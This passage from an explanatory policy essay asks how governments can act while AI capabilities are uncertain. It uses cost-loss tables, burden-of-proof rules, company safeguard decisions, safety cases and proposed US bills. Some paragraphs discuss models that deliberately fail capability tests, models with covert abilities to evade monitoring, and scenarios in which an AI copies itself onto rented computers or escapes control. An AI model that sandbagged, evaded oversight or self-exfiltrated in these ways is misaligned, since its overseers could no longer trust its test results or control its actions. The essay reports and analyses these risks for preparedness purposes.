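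That experiment does not show that the agent would have behaved differently in a test. But if a model might hold back, a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. Suppose testers think there is an even chance that a model can do a task, and that a capable model would pass their test 90 per cent of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to 9 per cent. If there is also a one-in-five chance that a capable model would recognise the test and fail on purpose, the chance that it has the ability after a failure is 22 per cent. A pass is still equally strong evidence of ability, because a model cannot fake an ability if the test checks the result properly.

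To check whether a model is holding back, testers can look in its written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, make the test more realistic, or train the model further on the task to see whether its score jumps. None of these methods is certain to work, so an assessment that relies on tests the model failed should report which methods the testers tried and what they found.

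## How can a government decide before the capability is settled?

Even a well-worded assessment gives an official a probability, not an answer. Weather forecasters have a simple way to act on a probability, the cost-loss rule. It is worth preparing for an event when

*p* > *C*/*L*,

where *p* is the probability of the event, *C* is the cost of preparing and *L* is the loss that preparing avoids. A farmer who can save £1,000 worth of fruit by spending £100 on covers should buy them whenever the chance of frost is above 10 per cent.

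The British government could have applied this rule to automated hacking, which it rated "unlikely", a band with a midpoint of 30 per cent. Suppose, with invented figures, that automated attacks would cause £2 billion of damage, and that a £60 million programme to help volunteers repair widely used software would prevent a fifth of it, or £400 million. Then *C*/*L* is 15 per cent, half the chance of attack, so the programme is worth paying for even though the attacks will probably not come in the period.

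Using the full £2 billion as *L* would be a mistake because it would lower the break-even probability to 3 per cent by counting damage the programme could not prevent.

Officials often know less than this. Even if experts can say only that the chance is between 5 and 40 per cent, officials can still use the rule to settle some decisions.

| Measure (invented figures) | Cost | Loss avoided | Break-even probability | Decision |
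|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a lead agency and rehearse a response | £4 million | £100 million | 4% | Prepare, since even 5% is enough |
| Help volunteers repair software | £60 million | £400 million | 15% | Depends on the true probability |
| Replace every old government computer system | £900 million | £2 billion | 45% | Do not prepare on these grounds, since even 40% is too low |

Officials can compare the two mistakes they could make about the repair programme. If the true chance is 5 per cent, the programme avoids an expected £20 million of damage, which is £40 million less than it costs. If the chance is 40 per cent, a government that does nothing gives up an expected net benefit of £100 million. Officials who want to keep their worst mistake small would therefore pay for the programme.

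The loss may be as uncertain as the probability. If the repairs would prevent only £150 million of damage, the programme would at best break even at any probability in the range. The rule also gives every pound of damage equal weight, whereas a government may reasonably pay extra to avoid a disaster from which the country could not recover.

### When it pays to wait

Officials can also wait for better evidence. Whether they should depends on the lead time of the defence.

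Suppose the true chance of attack is equally likely to be 5 or 40 per cent, and a year of research would reveal which. Any attacks would begin in two years, and the repair programme would prevent £200 million of damage a year for two years. If the government starts now, its expected net benefit is £30 million, which is 22.5 per cent (the average chance of attack) of £400 million, minus the programme's £60 million cost.

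| Time to set up the programme | Start now | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| One year | £30 million | £50 million |
| Two years | £30 million | £10 million |

If the programme takes one year, the government can wait for the research, cancel if the chance turns out to be 5 per cent, and still be ready in time if it is 40 per cent. Waiting is worth £20 million more than starting now, so the government should be willing to pay up to that much for the research. If the programme takes two years, a government that waits will be a year late and suffer half the damage it could have prevented, so it should start now, even though the costs and probabilities are the same.

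Many defences have some parts that take a long time to prepare and others that can be added quickly. A government could train staff and write the legal powers now, then wait to buy expensive equipment until it knows more. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology did something similar when it started work early on post-quantum encryption.

### Acting when nobody can rule out the danger

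A company or government can also decide in advance what finding will make it act. It might act only when tests show that a model is dangerous, or it might act unless tests show that the model is safe. These rules produce opposite decisions when the evidence is unclear.

Anthropic followed the more cautious rule in May 2025. Its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a danger threshold, and for any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" one. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, which were meant to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them.

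The company could act so quickly because it had started early. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stronger safeguards, but it began building them anyway because it expected that a later model might.

The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' questions and the model's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic also used more than 100 security measures to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. One measure limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights, which would slow a thief because the file is very large. The safeguards required some extra computing and occasionally blocked a legitimate question. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

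OpenAI made a comparable decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI's threshold for stronger safeguards was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

The two companies took much the same action but set different burdens of proof. Anthropic's policy required it to act unless it could show that the model was well below the threshold. OpenAI presented its decision as a voluntary precaution, which gives less assurance about what it would do the next time the evidence was unclear.

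RAND's 2024 experiment on biological attacks shows how much the burden of proof matters. The experiment could not rule out a gain of 0.8 points from using AI. Suppose officials had decided that a gain of half a point would be dangerous. They would have done nothing if the rule required evidence of danger, because the result was not statistically significant, but they would have acted if the rule required them to rule the danger out, because a gain of that size was still possible.

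The burden of proof also affects how much testing companies do. A company that must show its model is safe has a reason to pay for a large experiment, but if the government has to prove the model is dangerous, the company may be better off running a small experiment or none.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, even afterwards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI will speed up AI research beyond what people can manage. METR, which had extensive access to private data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then. That finding would require action under a policy that applies unless the company can rule out a crossing, but not under one that applies only after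 a definite crossing.

Anthropic had also revised this threshold and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous risk report. A revision may correct a badly written threshold, but a government that relies on a company's thresholds has to check whether their meaning has changed since it made its plans.

### Safe because it is not capable enough

Developers increasingly explain their decisions in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument that a safety case can use. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. A control argument is that outside measures, such as monitoring, would stop the system from causing one. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would behave well even though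 it could do harm. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that people have good reason to trust.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability at first and to need the other arguments as AI became more powerful. An inability argument is a capability denial used as the basis for a decision, so it has the same weaknesses as other denials. It may depend on poor elicitation, or on tests that the model failed deliberately. Even if it is correct, it applies only until a model gains the missing ability.

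A developer can estimate how long it will be able to argue that its models are unable to cause a certain harm. Suppose that causing the harm requires tasks four times as long as the best model can complete, and that the length of task the best model can complete doubles every 135 days, as Greenblatt estimated for 2025. The inability argument would then last for two doublings, or about nine months. If the developer needs a year to build good monitoring, it should have started three months ago.

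Tests can also become too easy to support a claim that a model lacks a capability. METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. METR wanted a quick upper limit on what the model could do, but the model did too well for METR to set one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on the general trend and on a little extra information from Anthropic. It had also seen the model sometimes misread complicated instructions and choose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

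That is a reasonable basis for a judgement, but weaker than a test the model clearly fails. By November, Kinniment and colleagues were warning in the title of METR's latest results that capabilities relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure".

METR's reviewers found that Anthropic's broader assurances also depended on what its models could not do. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered the danger that a model would pursue aims its developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or how it had trained the models to behave. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"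 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it, though Jurkovic and colleagues said the company removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed, based on some examples the company had left out of the public version.

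Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges this dependence. The first claim in its argument about misalignment is that Anthropic's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning abilities to do harm without being caught. The first limitation it lists is that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. A blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

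An official should therefore treat "low risk" in such a report as a statement about present models, and ask what will keep the risk low when they improve. Control arguments do not become outdated in the same way, but the controls can fail without anyone noticing. According to the same blog post, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before the company found it.

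A safety case can at least state which future models it covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an earlier case in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and applied that conclusion to later models only within a stated scope. A regulator could require developers to state such a scope and to write a new safety case before using a model outside it.

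### Planning around what the government can do

Every approach so far requires some judgement about AI. Officials can avoid part of that judgement by asking what the government itself would need to be able to do in a crisis. Military and emergency planners call this capability-based planning. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI.

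They start by criticizing the usual method, in which a government ranks dangers by likelihood and impact and prepares for the worst. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners had not anticipated that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19, so many of their preparations did not suit the disease. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those it considers extremely unlikely.

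The two-year limit is a serious problem for any defence that takes longer than that to build. One that takes five years would be ready three years late, even if the assessment described the danger accurately at every stage.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest beginning with a wide range of possible crises, without trying to decide which is most likely. They used four types: attacks with biological weapons, cyber attacks, people using AI to seize power, and AI escaping human control. Within each type, they varied three features, including whether someone intended the harm and whether a person had to approve the AI's actions. They did this to avoid choosing only the crises they already had in mind. By comparison, 12 of the 15 scenarios on an American list from the 2000s were about terrorism.

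For each crisis, the researchers ask whether a particular government power would help, whether officials could use it in time without preparing, and whether anything else could replace it. One of their examples is a model that copies itself onto rented computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can work out who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power would let that agency order the computers shut down.

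In a small trial, bringing the right institutions together and acting jointly with other countries were the most widely useful powers, ranking at or near the top under most of the strategies the researchers tried. This suggests that governments could work on both without first agreeing about the risk. But coordination was seldom enough to end a crisis. Bringing institutions together would have ended 4 per cent of crises by itself, compared with 32 per cent for containing AI systems already in use.

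The trial also suggested that partial preparation may not help much if people lose control of an AI system. In some of these crises, the government needed 12 of the 13 powers the team had rated and had no substitute for any of them. Biological and cyber attacks seemed easier to handle with existing institutions.

These results are very preliminary. The team rated only 13 of 65 powers, assessed each at most twice, and used its own members as judges. It said its rankings were tentative. Its two main recommendations require few enough resources to be sensible anyway. They are that a government should decide now which institution would lead in each type of crisis, and check whether officials already have working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators.

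Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not determine when a government should pay for the more expensive powers. The cost-loss rule could help with that decision, but it requires the probabilities that the method was designed to avoid.

### Resilience, and how far precaution should go

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also want governments to prepare without relying on a single forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions take time to adopt it. They recommended resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

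"AI as Normal Technology" favours defences close to where the harm would happen. For example, email filters and security software can stop a scam message whether a person or an AI wrote it. The paper opposes limiting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, partly because few other defences may exist if those companies' safeguards fail.

They also argued that reducing uncertainty should be a policy goal in itself. Governments could fund research on risks, require companies to report how people use and misuse their systems, and protect employees who reveal problems. The repair programme example supports this, since a year's research there was worth up to £20 million, but only when the defence was quick to build.

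Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate. If they are right, the cost-loss rule is useful for software repairs but much less useful for the largest dangers.

The rule also has a weakness when the possible disaster is very large. If a £60 million programme would avoid a £1 trillion disaster, it is worth paying for if the disaster's probability is above 0.006 per cent, or about 1 in 17,000. Nobody can distinguish a probability that small from one ten times smaller. Without a requirement for evidence, anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster can therefore use the rule to justify almost any expense.

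A rule based on harms nobody can rule out has the same problem, because every new technology has some. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions have dangers of their own, so a strict rule against taking unproven risks would forbid the precautions too. Blocking a medical AI system, for example, might prevent some deaths and cause others.

This is a good objection to precaution as a general principle, but governments can limit the precautions they adopt. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4, for example, covered one class of weapons, left the model on sale and came with a condition for removing them. Officials can also ask for evidence that a precaution would work, even when there is little evidence about the danger. A government unsure whether AI can design a human virus should still check that a defence would stop such a virus before buying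 it.

Resilience works best against harms that begin small, because people can learn from the early cases and improve their defences. It offers less protection against a disaster that arrives suddenly or leaves little chance of recovery.

### Who has to prove what in the American bills

By December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in what happens when the tests are inconclusive.

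| Proposal | Main approach | If the regulator cannot tell whether a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before release | The model probably stays unreleased |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards, but a power to block | The developer can probably release it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft from three House members) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm | The government gets better evidence, and the developer pays if the model harms others |

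The last column is an inference from how the bills work, and the actual answer would depend on the bills' detailed wording. MONITOR puts most of the burden on the developer. Hashim and colleagues note that it would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law.

The SAFE AI Act would impose liability for a model's unintended actions, so nobody would have to settle beforehand what the model can do. Liability gives a developer that privately thinks its model is dangerous a reason to hold it back, whatever it tells the regulator. It works poorly for the worst disasters because no company could pay for them.

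Anthropic circulated a draft bill of its own, which *Politico* published in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the bill would make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the bill was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but objected that it would override many state laws. He quoted another critic, Nathan Calvin, who said the draft seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a model.

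If Calvin is right, the draft would have put the burden of proof on the government, whereas Anthropic's May 2025 policy put it on the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the draft better.

Voluntary rules can also change. Calvin complained that the latest version of Anthropic's policy had dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. A government that wants a fixed burden of proof therefore has to put it into law, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after the bill passed. If task length kept doubling every 135 days, AI would by then be completing tasks about 16 times as long as those it could complete when the bill passed.
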